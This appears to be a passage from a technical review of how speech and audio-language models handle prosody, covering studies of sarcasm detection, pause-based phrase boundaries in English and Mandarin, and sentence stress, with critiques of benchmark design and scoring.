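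Jeong (2018) lists further uses of rising intonation, including surprised questions, contradictory questions and requests for confirmation. In uptalk, the speaker may not be asking anything: "Hello! My name is Anna? I'll be your waitress?" A voice assistant that treated every final rise as a request for information would misunderstand her. Uptalk doesn't necessarily sound unsure, either. In *Talking it up*, Tomlinson and Fox Tree found that listeners rated speakers as more uncertain when the speakers drew out their sounds, but that rising pitch was unrelated to the ratings.

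The shape of the rise also affects whether people hear a question. Sostarics (2023) cites evidence that a statement with a shallow rise is more likely to sound like an assertion than one with a steep rise. In *The Meaning of Intonation in Yes-No Questions in American English*, Hedberg, Sosa and Görgülü (2014) analysed 410 yes-no questions from natural speech and found that the low rise was by far the most common contour. A clear minimal pair should therefore contrast a full fall with a steep rise from a low accent.

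A synthetic question made by raising the pitch of only the last syllable may lack some of the cues a human speaker would provide. Petrone, Lonobile and colleagues presented 16 French sentences as both assertions and incredulous questions. The two versions differed in their final contour and also earlier in the sentence, for example in the width of their pitch range. Other languages may differ from French in this.

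Surprise also complicates the answer options, because an incredulous "You like John?" is both a question and an expression of surprise. A model forced to choose between "question" and "surprise" can be marked wrong for either answer. A test could avoid this by using one item for whether the speaker wants a reply and another for whether the speaker expected the news. Steepness and word order help with the first item. Pitch range helps with the second, since Lai found it to be the best cue to surprise in "right" and "really". Peng and Nuchged trace the simpler contrast between question and statement through a model's layers.

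### How sarcasm sounds

Sarcasm requires a further step: the listener must recognise the tone and then use it to reject the literal meaning. Duration is the steadiest acoustic cue, as sarcastic speech tends to be slower and longer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, describe this as one of the most consistent markers across languages, which fits the literature search on irony mentioned earlier.

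Studies disagree far more about pitch. Chen and colleagues cite three that found lower average pitch in sarcastic speech and three that found higher. They present this as a disagreement within English, but two of the three that found higher pitch examined French and Dutch, as their titles show, so part of the conflict may be between languages. Results also conflict within a single language. In Cantonese, Cheang and Pell reported higher pitch in 2009, while Lan and Mok reported lower pitch in 2025, after prompting native Hong Kong speakers more naturally.

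Chen and colleagues also measured 66 acoustic features in two collections of recordings. MUStARD++ has 1,202 English clips from sitcoms, and MSCD has 2,705 Mandarin clips from televised stand-up comedy. About half of each is sarcastic. In both collections, sarcastic speech was longer than other speech. In the English clips, it also had louder peaks and lower pitch. In the Mandarin clips, it had longer pauses and more rises and falls in pitch, but average pitch was not among the leading cues.

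These differences are averages, and the English ones are modest. Median pitch differed by 0.40 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If pitch values follow a bell curve, a random sarcastic clip will be lower in pitch than a random non-sarcastic one only about 61% of the time. Even a perfect measurement of pitch would not be enough for a listener to tell whether most English clips are sarcastic.

People can nonetheless recognise sarcasm from prosody alone. According to Chen and colleagues, experiments have shown that they can do this even from the opening of a sentence, before they hear any of the words that carry the sarcasm. The closest figure to listeners' accuracy in the recent work on detectors measures how often they agree with each other. In *ProSarc* (Singh, Sood and colleagues, 2026), two people labelled 50 television clips as sarcastic or not from the sound alone, and they agreed on 68%.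 If they had labelled at random, with the same overall numbers of "sarcastic" answers, they would have agreed on 51%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.34. The clips were the 50 that an automatic detector was least certain about, so people would presumably agree more often on ordinary ones.

### More audio, more false alarms

Chen and colleagues' main experiment, from August 2026, tested whether Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni (both 2025) can use these cues. The models had to answer true or false to whether a clip was sarcastic, and they received it in five forms:

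| Condition | Transcript | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Yes | None |
| Speech only | No | Full voice |
| Prosody only | No | Voice below 300 Hz |
| Text and speech | Yes | Full voice |
| Text and prosody | Yes | Voice below 300 Hz |

The 300 Hz filter works because a speaker's fundamental frequency is mostly below that limit, while the detail that distinguishes vowels and consonants from one another is mostly above it. The filtered clips keep the pitch contour, rhythm and changes in loudness, like a conversation heard through a wall. To confirm that the words were gone, Chen and colleagues ran a speech recogniser on the clips. After filtering, its character error rate rose from 9% to 91% for English and from 14% to 154% for Mandarin. The Mandarin rate exceeds 100% because the recogniser also inserted characters that nobody had said.

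Given only the filtered audio, without the transcript, Qwen3-Omni almost never classified a clip as sarcastic, and Qwen2.5-Omni did not reliably distinguish sarcastic clips from non-sarcastic ones. The models may be unable to interpret prosody, or they may have failed only because the filtered audio sounds unlike ordinary speech.

Adding audio to the transcript made Qwen3-Omni more likely to label clips sarcastic. Compared with text alone, the full voice added false alarms on 9.8% of the English clips and removed misses on 7.5%. For Mandarin, the figures were 8.6% and 9.7%. The filtered audio raised false alarms by about as much. Qwen2.5-Omni shifted the same way in Mandarin but hardly at all in English. Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that audio inflates false alarms "without improving true positive detection", but the drop in misses in their own counts means that Qwen3-Omni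 did detect more sarcasm.

On balance, the sound made Qwen3-Omni wrong about 2.3 more English clips in every hundred, and about 1.1 fewer Mandarin clips. Yet its English score went up by 2.7 points. The reason is the measure, F1, which combines precision (the share of "sarcastic" answers that are right) with recall (the share of sarcastic clips that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

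F1 does not count sincere remarks correctly recognised as sincere, so a model can raise its score by labelling more remarks sarcastic. On a balanced test, a program that labels every remark sarcastic has 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 66.7%. Chen and colleagues draw their chance line at 50%, which makes the models look better than they are. On the largest part of the English data, Qwen3-Omni's average F1 was 67.2% from text alone and 65.5% with the voice added.

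The English gain of 2.7 points was fragile. It is an average over three sets of clips, and the voice lowered the score in the largest set, which has 841 of the 1,202 clips. The rise came from the other two sets, which have about 180 clips each.

### The profile of a false alarm

To find out what set off the false alarms, Chen and colleagues collected the sincere clips that the models had judged correctly from text but called sarcastic with either kind of audio added. They compared these with sincere clips that the models had judged correctly with audio. The numbers in the table are Cohen's d, first for real sarcasm against sincere speech, and then for false alarms against those correctly judged clips:

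| | English sitcoms | Mandarin stand-up |
|---|---|---|
| Real sarcasm | Louder peaks (0.47), lower median pitch (−0.40), longer (0.32) | More total pausing (0.80), longer (0.76), more pitch peaks (0.74) |
| False alarms | Higher maximum pitch (0.27), wider pitch range (0.26), more frequent pauses (0.22) | Higher average pitch (0.38), more irregular pauses (0.36), longer maximum pause (0.36) |

In English, sarcastic sitcom characters lower their pitch, but the models tended to label sincere, high-pitched clips as sarcastic. In Mandarin, the models also associated high pitch with sarcasm, although the number of pitch movements was a better indicator. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models rely on a stereotype of expressive speech, in which anything high-pitched and halting counts as sarcasm.

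The reasoning that Qwen3-Omni writes before it answers fits this account. When a speaker sincerely said "You had no relationship!!", the model described the delivery as exaggerated and playful and the words as serious, then cited the contrast as proof of irony. Relying on this contrast may also explain why false alarms increased when the transcript accompanied the audio, since there has to be a literal meaning for the tone to contradict. But written reasoning is weak evidence about what determined an answer, so Chen and colleagues also changed the sound directly.

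### Raising the pitch and stretching the pauses

They took a separate set of sincere clips that the models had judged correctly with audio, 95 in English and 268 in Mandarin, and gave them the profile of a false alarm. They raised the pitch by 8.8%, about one and a half semitones. In English they also made the existing pauses 1.49 times as long, and in Mandarin they lengthened selected pauses to make the pattern less regular. The words, speaker and setting stayed the same.

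The models then called 34% to 61% of the English clips sarcastic, and 19% to 41% of the Mandarin ones. Qwen3-Omni had the highest rate, 60.5%, when given the English transcript and the filtered voice. When Chen and colleagues reversed the change, lowering the pitch and evening out the pauses in clips that had caused false alarms, 30% to 56% of the answers became correct.

A model can therefore respond strongly to prosody and still misread it. People usually complain that audio-language models follow the words and ignore the voice, and the usual remedy would be to make them more sensitive to sound. For these models, that could make matters worse, at least for sincere speakers with lively voices. Testers also need to check that a model's answer changes in the right direction when the delivery changes, because a change alone doesn't prove understanding.

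The main manipulation used only clips that had been answered correctly before editing, and the reverse manipulation used only clips that had been answered wrongly, so any disturbance could only raise the error rate in the first and lower it in the second. Running clips through the same software without altering their pitch or pauses would show how many answers change anyway. The software did affect audio quality, as an automatic rating of the English clips fell by 0.30 points from 2.88.

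The changes were also partly real cues to sarcasm, although Chen and colleagues write that neither pitch level nor pause structure matches the signature of real sarcasm. Stretching pauses makes an utterance longer, and longer utterances were more often sarcastic in both corpora. In Mandarin, total pausing was the strongest cue. Chen and colleagues also cite a study in which English listeners found speech more sarcastic when its duration increased and its pitch changed. Some people might therefore agree with the models about the altered clips. The raised pitch in English is clearer evidence of misreading, because it moved the clips away from real sarcasm in that corpus, but the experiment altered pitch and pauses together.

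Chen and colleagues repeated the test on Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview (2025). Adding audio to the transcript increased its false alarms by about 13 percentage points in English and by 4 to 5 in Mandarin. The altered clips they had designed around the Qwen models' errors flipped 4.7% to 17.1% of its answers, though the processing alone could easily explain the lower end of that range. When they designed new alterations around Gemini's errors, the rate for English speech without a transcript rose by a further 21 points, so Gemini seems to have its own stereotype, which only partly overlaps with Qwen's.

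### Separating the words from the delivery

In *CLASH* (September 2026), Sun, Li and colleagues made four versions of every clip, altering the words and the prosody separately, and played them to Qwen3-Omni without a transcript. To remove the prosody, they set the pitch of the English clips to a constant value and evened out the loudness. They only halved the pitch variation in Mandarin, where pitch also distinguishes words. To remove the words, they kept the pitch contour but replaced the changing resonances of the mouth with a fixed one, so that every sound had roughly the same vowel quality. They kept the timing the same in every version.

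They then measured how strongly the model preferred "yes" over "no", not just which answer it gave. The table shows the AUROC for this preference score, which is the probability that a random sarcastic clip scores higher than a random sincere one, so 0.5 is chance. MUStARD is an earlier English sitcom corpus with 690 clips, and CMMA has 3,960 Mandarin utterances from conversations.

| Version | MUStARD | CMMA |
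|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.775 | 0.734 |
| Words kept, prosody flattened | 0.669 | 0.688 |
| Prosody kept, words removed | 0.370 | 0.549 |
| Both altered | 0.343 | 0.471 |

The words clearly contributed most to detecting sarcasm. Unlike F1, AUROC doesn't rise just because a model predicts "sarcastic" more often, which makes the comparison more convincing.

A model without useful information should score near 0.5, but the two English values are far below that. Sun and colleagues traced much of this to duration. The sarcastic clips lasted 5.77 seconds on average and the others 4.45, and duration alone ranked the clips with an AUROC of 0.660. But when Qwen3-Omni received unintelligible speech, its preference for "yes" fell as the clips got longer, so it used the most consistent cue to sarcasm in the wrong direction. After Sun and colleagues balanced the two classes for duration, the advantage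 of words over prosody in MUStARD shrank from 0.299 to 0.135 (95% interval 0.094 to 0.210). In CMMA it barely changed, at 0.148.

Prosody still affected the model internally. With the words removed, restoring the natural pitch made "yes" more likely for 82.5% of the MUStARD clips and 74.8% of the CMMA clips. But it did so almost equally for sarcastic and sincere clips. The size of the change distinguished the two with an AUROC of only 0.524 in MUStARD and 0.566 in CMMA, and the model still answered "no" every time. The answers alone would therefore have hidden the effect of pitch, and the shift toward "yes" could be mistaken for an understanding of it.

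This fits what Chen and colleagues found with the filtered voice. Without words, Qwen3-Omni says "no" whatever the melody, and once it has a transcript to set against the melody, it says "yes" too often. (The two groups used different versions of the model, one that reasons in writing and one that answers directly, so the match isn't exact.)

Natural delivery did help when the words were also present. On MUStARD, flattening the prosody lowered the AUROC by 0.106, and most of that loss remained when Sun and colleagues compared only clips by the same speaker. Part of the loss may come from damage to the words, because the processing raised a speech recogniser's error rate by 11 percentage points. However, they also had a synthesiser read the transcripts in a neutral voice, and the AUROC was still only 0.687, even though the recogniser transcribed this speech more accurately than the originals.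 The original recordings therefore contained something useful beyond the words. This could be the actors' intonation or the studio audience's laughter, both of which were missing from the synthetic speech.

### ProSarc and the limits of comedy

Laughter is one reason television comedy is a doubtful source of test material. When Chen and colleagues used software to remove it from their recordings, the models' F1 scores generally fell, most of all in English. The models raised fewer false alarms but missed more sarcasm. A model that partly relies on laughter would show this pattern, though the software may also have damaged the voices.

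The same worry applies to ProSarc, a small detector that Singh and colleagues trained only to detect sarcasm and released in June 2026. It receives only audio. One branch summarises the whole utterance with ten measurements, including average pitch, pitch range and energy. Another uses WavLM-Large, a speech encoder, to follow the sound from moment to moment. A third component scores how far the two diverge, on the theory that a sarcastic speaker departs from their own emotional baseline. On MUStARD++, ProSarc reached an F1 of 75.3% and an accuracy of 73.3%, against an F1 of 66.6% for the best earlier audio-only system in their comparison.

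If the errors are evenly spread, an accuracy of 73.3% amounts to about 0.16 bits of information per clip. That's close to the 0.20 bits that Yadavalli and colleagues estimated for the acoustic surplus of sarcasm in television comedy, which suggests that ProSarc extracts much of what trained classifiers have so far found in such recordings. The 0.16-bit estimate is imprecise, though, because the 95% interval for the F1 runs from 65.6% to 84.9%, and the complete system scored only 70.8% in a separate run that measured each component's contribution.

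Audio-only models also have access to the words. A speech encoder such as WavLM represents them along with the melody, so ProSarc may recognise sarcastic phrases. When Singh and colleagues gave a classifier only hand-crafted acoustic measurements, it got 53.5% right on MUStARD++, barely better than chance.

ProSarc did worse outside the sitcoms. On 1,000 clips of spontaneous podcast speech, its F1 was 62.9%, below the 66.7% a program would get by always answering "sarcastic", although its accuracy of 63.6% was better than chance. Singh and colleagues attribute the drop to background noise, a wider variety of speakers and subtler delivery. The labels could also be a factor, because language models helped to produce them. On 213 German clips, its accuracy was 61.5%, and its F1 could be anywhere from 44.5% to 86.7%.

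Sitcom actors exaggerate so that the audience will get the joke, and the same few characters recur, so a detector can learn that one character is usually sarcastic and then recognise the voice. Stand-up has its own conventions, and the long pauses that mark sarcasm in the Mandarin clips may partly be comic timing. Television can also show sarcasm visually. When Singh and colleagues showed a third person the video of the 50 uncertain clips, that person marked a sarcastic passage in all of them, including 12 that neither of the two listeners had considered sarcastic. The descriptions mentioned pursed lips and polite smiles. However, the instructions were to mark where the sarcasm began, peaked and ended, which encourages a viewer to find some. A model that misses such a clip may still have used all the information in the audio.

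The English results in all three studies come from MUStARD or its successor MUStARD++, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across three separate sources would be. The corpora also lack minimal pairs. Their sarcastic and sincere clips differ in wording and story context, so a model can score well above chance without using the voice.

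## Testing pauses and phrase boundaries

Long pauses misled the models about sarcasm, but they more often show how a speaker groups words. Grouping is easier to test than sarcasm in one respect, because the grammar allows two readings that a tester can write down in advance. The tester can then ask which one the recording conveys.

### How speakers mark a break

Speakers tend to lengthen sounds before a phrase boundary. *Word Lengthening as a Function of Utterance Position* (2026) cites the phonetician Dennis Klatt, who found that vowels at the end of a phrase lasted about 40 milliseconds longer in read speech than comparable vowels elsewhere. Seifart and colleagues found that speakers of ten very different languages lengthen the last word of an utterance in spontaneous speech. Pitch also changes at the boundary, and in English it often rises slightly to show that more is coming.

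Phrases often end without a silence. In *The Use of Prosody in Syntactic Disambiguation*, Price, Ostendorf and colleagues (1991) graded the breaks between words in recordings by radio newscasters, from 0 for words that run together to 6 for the end of a sentence. They found silence at only 48 of the 212 breaks at level 4, which marks the end of a full intonational phrase, and at 17 of the 25 breaks at level 5. A program that looked only for silence would miss more than three-quarters of the level 4 breaks. It would do better to measure how long the words last. In *Using prosody to avoid ambiguity*, Snedeker and Trueswell (2003) cite experiments that set duration against pitch, in which duration had more influence on the structure that listeners heard.

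### "Professional reviewers and authors"

Gao and colleagues use this phrase to illustrate ambiguity from pauses in ADU-Bench. It has two structures:

- [professional] [reviewers and authors], in which the adjective applies to both groups of people
- [professional reviewers] [and authors], in which it applies only to the reviewers

To convey that both the reviewers and the authors are professional, a speaker can draw out the end of "professional", perhaps pause, and then run "reviewers and authors" together. To limit the adjective to the reviewers, the speaker runs "professional reviewers" together, lengthens "reviewers", lets the pitch rise and then adds "and authors". If the breaks after "professional" and "reviewers" are equally strong, the listener still has to guess which meaning is intended.

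A model that explained this example correctly could lose marks if it were graded against Gao and colleagues' explanation. They paraphrase "professional" as "smart" and take the second grouping to mean that the authors are not smart, but that grouping leaves open whether the authors are professional.

### Which ambiguities listeners can resolve

Price and colleagues tested which structures people can recover from prosody alone. They wrote 35 pairs of sentences, five for each of seven kinds of ambiguity. The two sentences in each pair had the same sequence of speech sounds, and each came at the end of a short paragraph that settled its meaning. Four newscasters read the paragraphs in their normal broadcasting style, without knowing that they contained test sentences, and recorded the two versions at least a few days apart.

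The researchers then cut the sentences out of their paragraphs and played them to between 12 and 17 listeners per newscaster, mostly engineering students who had come for free pizza. The listeners chose which of two written contexts fitted what they had heard. They were right 84% of the time, although they said they were confident of only 52% of their answers. The table gives the percentage correct for each reading:

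| What the listener had to decide | First reading | Second reading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle phrase goes with the words before it, or after it | 94 | 95 | 95 |
| Phrase renames what came before, or doesn't | 92 | 91 | 92 |
| Ending is a tag question, or isn't | 95 | 81 | 88 |
| Clause is an aside, or isn't | 77 | 96 | 86 |
| Small word is a particle, or a preposition | 82 | 81 | 82 |
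| Final phrase goes with a distant word, or the adjacent one | 78 | 63 | 71 |
| Second clause is independent, or subordinate | 88 | 54 | 71 |

"Danny wrote to his friend from Dallas" and "He saw the man with glasses", the pause example from C3, both end with the kind of phrase in the sixth row. Listeners averaged only 71% on such sentences, even with professional voices. A model that scored 70% on them might be about as good as a person, so human scores are worth collecting for each type of sentence as well as for the whole test.

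In the bottom row, the newscasters put a major break in the same place in both versions, so listeners had few prosodic cues and tended to choose the independent clause. The top row's score is high, but four of its five pairs differed in where the comma stood, so the newscasters could see from the script where to break. The exception, "Professional reviewers and authors", has no comma in either reading.

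A test can mark correct interpretations wrong if it treats the speaker's intended meaning as the right answer. In one recording, a newscaster read a sentence that had no tag question but put a major break where the tag version would have had one, and 92% of listeners chose the tag version. They had interpreted the break correctly, but a test scored against the script would mark them wrong, along with any model that did the same.

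### Whether ordinary speakers supply the cue

Price and colleagues expected people without broadcasting experience to use similar cues, but less consistently and clearly. Snedeker and Trueswell tested untrained speakers with a game. Two volunteers sat on opposite sides of a screen with identical sets of toys, including a large flower, a frog holding a small flower and a frog holding nothing. "Tap the frog with the flower" can mean using the large flower to tap a frog, or tapping the frog that holds the small flower. An experimenter showed the speaker one of these actions, the speaker said the sentence from memory, and the listener tried to reproduce the action.

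In the first experiment, with 32 pairs of volunteers, listeners chose the right meaning about 70% of the time. That is close to the 71% for final phrases in the newscasters' recordings, though the tasks differed.

For the second experiment, Snedeker and Trueswell secretly changed the speaker's toys so that only the intended meaning made sense, while the listener's toys still allowed both. Listeners now did little better than chance, at about 54%. The average durations, in milliseconds, show why:

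| | Both meanings possible: flower as tool | Both meanings possible: frog that has it | One meaning possible: flower as tool | One meaning possible: frog that has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb ("tap") | 348 | 393 | 343 | 341 |
| Silence after the verb | 63 | 147 | 56 | 63 |
| Noun ("frog") | 440 | 302 | 353 | 331 |
| Silence after the noun | 302 | 27 | 30 | 19 |

When the toys allowed both meanings of "with the flower", speakers made the noun before the phrase 138 milliseconds longer if the flower was a tool, and the pause after the noun 275 milliseconds longer. When the toys allowed only one meaning, these differences shrank to 22 and 11 milliseconds.

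Nearly all the speakers in the first experiment had noticed the ambiguity, according to interviews afterwards. More than half of those asked to describe the frog in the second experiment had noticed it too, but their listeners did no better than the listeners of speakers who hadn't. Not noticing the ambiguity therefore doesn't fully explain the second result. Snedeker and Trueswell conclude that speakers reliably mark the structure only when the situation leaves it ambiguous. Awareness may still be necessary, since they could not devise a truly ambiguous situation without speakers noticing the ambiguity.

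Others dispute that speakers mark structure only when they need to. Schafer, Speer and colleagues also used a game, with fragments such as "When that moves the square will...", where the clause break comes after "moves", and "When that moves the square it...", where it comes after "square". Untrained speakers marked the difference reliably even when the conversation had already made the structure clear, although they varied in how they did it. *Prosodic disambiguation of syntactic structure* reports a similar result for instructions like "Put the dog in the basket on the star". A further experiment in that paper suggests that most speakers didn't yet know whether the situation was ambiguous when they started talking, so they may have had no chance to adapt. Snedeker and Casserly (2010) themselves wrote that untrained speakers systematically vary their prosody with the structure of the sentence.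 The remaining disagreement is about how strong and reliable the cues are.

Trained readers don't always provide these cues either. Snedeker and Trueswell describe a 1996 study by Allbritton and colleagues in which radio announcers read sentences such as "They rose early in May" inside a paragraph and mostly failed to make the meaning clear. They succeeded when the researchers showed them both meanings and asked them to read the sentence once for each. The newscasters in Price's study did well without such instruction, perhaps because many of their sentences contained a clause boundary or a comma.

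Speech for model tests usually comes from people who know which contrast they have to make, or from a synthesiser following a tag. Such recordings fairly test whether a model can use a phrase boundary at all, but they probably overstate how often callers produce a usable one, since callers may not mark boundaries when the situation seems obvious.

Callers also pause to think, so a model must avoid treating every silence as a phrase boundary. *VocalBench-DF* (2025) tests this skill. In one item, silences of up to a second interrupt "What — is — the largest planet — in our solar system?", and the right answer is still Jupiter. The open model MiniCPM-o 2.6 answered correctly. Teaching a model to disregard silence could improve its score on such questions but easily make it worse at using pauses to group words, so it would make sense to run both kinds of test.

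### What pauses add to the words

Ambiguous sentences are a small, carefully chosen sample of spoken language. In *Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure*, Min, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) studied how much a listener can learn about the structure of ordinary sentences from their timing. They used 298,000 sentences from unscripted video conversations between strangers and 44,000 from audiobooks. An automatic parser assigned a syntax tree to each sentence, and the researchers trained language models to predict this tree from the words, the duration of each word, the pauses between words, or combinations of these.

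Their measure is the same kind of uncertainty as in the acoustic surplus, in nats instead of bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The table gives the uncertainty that remained about where the brackets in the tree go:

| Information given to the model | Conversation | Audiobooks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 16.9 |
| Pauses | 12.7 | 16.1 |
| Word durations | 12.4 | 16.0 |
| Words | 2.83 | 5.76 |
| Words and pauses | 3.03 | 6.97 |
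| Words and durations | 3.06 | 7.13 |

Word durations reduced the uncertainty about how words were grouped by 10.2% in conversation and by about 5% in audiobooks. Someone who understood none of the words could therefore still learn something about the grouping, which matters for theories of how infants begin to learn grammar. The words alone reduced the uncertainty by about 80% in conversation, and adding pauses or durations did not reduce it further in either kind of speech.

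The last two rows are higher than the row for words alone, although extra information cannot increase the true uncertainty. Min and colleagues attribute this to their estimates. The text part of their model had extensive earlier training but the prosody part had none, so the combined model predicted the trees less well than it should have. They also suggest that few sentences in these collections need prosody to make their structure clear. If one sentence in a hundred had two equally likely structures and a pause showed which was meant, the average gain would be only 0.01 bits per sentence, but listeners would still need the pause to understand that sentence.

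A more serious problem is that the parser worked from text. It would give "Danny wrote to his friend from Dallas" the same tree whether the speaker paused after "wrote" or after "friend". The trees therefore can't record the distinctions that prosody makes when the words are ambiguous, and a better prosody model would not recover them. The result is good evidence that, in typical sentences, timing mostly repeats information already in the words. It provides little evidence about sentences with two readings. Testing those requires recordings whose intended structure is known.

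### DEBATE

Guo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, collected 1,001 ambiguous Mandarin sentences. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a string of characters can sometimes divide in two ways, much as "Godisnowhere" can be "God is now here" or "God is nowhere". The sentences came from existing collections, social media and civil service examinations, and language models generated more in the same style, which people then checked. They fall into three groups:

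- In 401 sentences, the position of a pause decides the structure. In one of these, the apple is either tasty or not.
- In 400 sentences, stress decides the meaning. Emphasis on the whole of *xiǎng qǐlái le* means that the speaker has remembered something, while emphasis on *qǐlái* means that they want to get up.
- In 200 sentences, one character has two pronunciations. The character 重 can refer to a heavy, serious tone or to repetition, and the speaker has to pronounce it one way or the other.

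Ten native speakers, eight young adults and two older people, recorded every sentence on their own phones and laptops. Guo and colleagues marked the intended breaks and stresses in the script and told the speakers where to pause. A second person listened during each session and asked for a new take if something sounded wrong. The sessions produced 10,010 recordings, about 9.7 hours of speech.

The models received a recording and two possible meanings, and had to choose one. Guessing would score 50%. These are the average accuracies over the ten speakers:

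| Model | Pause | Stress | Pronunciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio (2024) | 55.6% | 51.6% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (2025) | 68.1% | 55.0% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2024) | 68.0% | 58.8% | 61.2% |

If the words favoured neither option, a score of 68% would mean the model used the pause in about 36% of cases and guessed in the rest. By the same calculation, Gemini would have used the stress in about 18% of cases and Qwen2.5-Omni in 10%.

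The words may well favour one option, though. There is one recording per speaker for each sentence, so the set does not systematically pair the two readings of each sentence, and the recorded reading may usually have been the more natural one. Guo and colleagues report no text-only baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 68% came from the sound. They also specified in the prompts which cue the models should use. For the pause items, the prompts described the length of silences as a primary cue to sentence structure.

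With only 401 sentences, the standard error of the pause scores could be as large as 2.3 percentage points, regardless of the number of speakers. Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemini 2.0 Flash are clearly tied on pauses. They score 13 and 9 points higher on pauses than on stress, respectively, and these gaps are too large to be explained by the choice of sentences. Qwen2-Audio's 4-point gap could be due to chance.

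To compare the models with people, Guo and colleagues drew 50 recordings from each group, five by each speaker, and gave them to three volunteers from outside the study. The volunteers did better than the models in all three groups, and their scores varied less. Guo and colleagues plot this comparison but don't state the human accuracy, so readers can't tell how much of the gap a better model could close. A score near 68% on 50 items also has a standard error of 6.6 points.

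A second Mandarin test also found that models struggle with stress. *Can AI Understand Mandarin Speech Prosody?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mandarin Speech Prosody Benchmark, which has eight tasks, with items validated by experts, on prosody and its interaction with grammar, meaning and context. It tested six models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen2-Audio, GLM-4-Voice and MiniCPM-o 2.6. Some did well where the context offered plenty of help, as with irony, but they generally struggled when a speaker used stress to mark the focus of a sentence, and they did worse than people. The context may partly explain the success on irony, since a model could use it without detecting the tone.

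### Why pauses proved easier than stress

Guo and colleagues think pauses are easier for models than stress because pauses are explicit and have a clear start and end, while stress involves several subtle changes at once. Their recordings probably made pauses even easier to detect. Newscasters reading naturally left silence at fewer than a quarter of ordinary phrase boundaries, but speakers told to pause at a mark in the script are likely to leave silence there. DEBATE may therefore mainly test detection of silence, and models could do worse on boundaries marked only by longer syllables and pitch.

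Lengthening is also harder to interpret than silence because stress produces it too, whereas a silence is not a sign of stress on the word where it falls. Price and colleagues found longer vowels both in prominent syllables and before major breaks, and the longest where the two coincided. In *When focus shapes the flow*, Xu and Hsu (2025) measured syllable durations in Mandarin phrases made up of a number, a measure word and a noun, and found that contrastive stress on the number disrupted the usual grouping. A long syllable may therefore be stressed or the last before a break, and a model has to work out which from the rest of the phrase.

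Training data offers another explanation. Guo and colleagues point out that models learn mostly from automatic transcripts, which rarely mark stress. These transcripts often include punctuation, though, which records some of the breaks. Lima, Galdino and Treviso (2026), in *SAMPA*, measured how many by running the recogniser Whisper on Brazilian Portuguese speech and counting its full stops, question marks and exclamation marks as boundaries. Whisper found 67% of the boundaries at which a speaker completes a unit, but only 37% of its marks were in the right place. Its F1 score was 0.479, compared with 0.362 for a classifier that used acoustic measurements and a correct transcript. Training Whisper on about 29 hours of speech with explicit boundary markers raised its F1 to as much as 0.730.

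Learning where speakers finish can therefore help a recogniser place full stops, although it can also place many of them from the words alone. The boundary in "professional reviewers and authors" is weaker than those in the Portuguese study, and standard punctuation doesn't mark it. That could be why GPT-4o did hardly better than a cascade on the pause items in ADU-Bench.

Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower on pronunciation than on pauses, which doesn't fit an explanation based only on how subtle the sound is. The two pronunciations of 重, *zhòng* and *chóng*, begin with different consonants and have different tones, which should be easier to detect than a slight emphasis. Chinese transcripts use the same character for both, so models trained on transcripts may not learn to distinguish them. The models may also have recognised the pronunciation but failed to connect it with the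 right meaning. Accuracy on two-choice questions can't separate these possibilities.

All these scores come from models released in 2024 or early 2025, and there is even less evidence for English. As of December 2026, English has a dedicated test of sentence stress, StressTest, but apparently no counterpart to DEBATE for phrase boundaries. C3 includes pauses among its 29 phonological items but doesn't score them separately. The toy experiment would be a good basis for an English test. A model could receive a written list of the toys and a recording of "Tap the frog with the flower", then choose between the two actions. Untrained speakers' recordings of both meanings would form natural minimal pairs, and the listeners' 70% is a rough estimate of how well a person would score.

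## Testing sentence stress

Someone accused of taking a book can reply "I didn't take your book", and what the accuser concludes will depend on which word the speaker stresses. Yosha, Maimon and Adi (2025), in *StressTest*, use this sentence to illustrate contrast:

| Stress | What the accuser is likely to conclude |
|---|---|
| **I** didn't take your book | Somebody else took it |
| I didn't **take** your book | The speaker did something else with it, such as borrow it |
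| I didn't take **your** book | The speaker took another person's book |
| I didn't take your **book** | The speaker took something else |

Linguists explain this through alternatives. In Rooth's *A theory of focus interpretation* (1992), a sentence with a stressed word has two semantic values. One is the ordinary proposition, here that the speaker didn't take the accuser's book. The other is a set of propositions formed by replacing the stressed word with others of the same kind, such as "I didn't take your book", "I didn't take Anna's book" and "I didn't take the library's book". Stressing "your" brings that set to mind, and the listener infers the reason, most likely that one of the other denials would be false and the speaker did take someone else's book. A speaker answering a list of accusations one by one might stress "your" without implying this.

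Stress can decide whether a sentence with a word like "only" is true. Suppose Mary insulted both Bill and Ann, and did nothing else to either of them. "Mary only insulted BILL" is then false, while "Mary only INSULTED Bill" is true.

### Default stress and chosen stress

A sentence has a main stress even when the speaker isn't contrasting anything. On one view, syntax determines where it falls. The Nuclear Stress Rule, which Noam Chomsky and Morris Halle formalised in 1968, puts it roughly on the last word that can take stress. In his 1972 article "Accent Is Predictable (If You're a Mind-Reader)", Dwight Bolinger objected that speakers place stress to suit their meaning.

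*The Structure of Intonational Meaning* discusses two examples from the linguist Susan Schmerling that neither view easily explains. In December 1972, after former president Truman had been critically ill for some time, Schmerling's mother told her "Truman DIED". A few weeks later former president Johnson died unexpectedly, and Schmerling's husband said "JOHNSON died". Both sentences have the same syntax, so syntax can't explain the difference in stress. But if stress simply went to the more informative word, "died" should have been stressed in the sentence about Johnson, whose death was a surprise, and not in the one about Truman.

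The book reconciles the two views by treating default stress as the placement that leaves open how much of the sentence is in focus. "John painted the SHED yesterday" can answer "What's new?", "What did John do?" or "What did John paint yesterday?". "JOHN painted the shed yesterday" can only answer "Who painted the shed yesterday?". Syntax therefore determines which word is stressed when the whole sentence is in focus, and the speaker's meaning narrows the choice when only part of it is.

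In "I didn't take your BOOK", the stress is in its default position, so the sentence could be a plain denial or a hint that the speaker took something else. A test that counts only the hint as correct works only if the speaker stressed "book" more than a plain denial would need.

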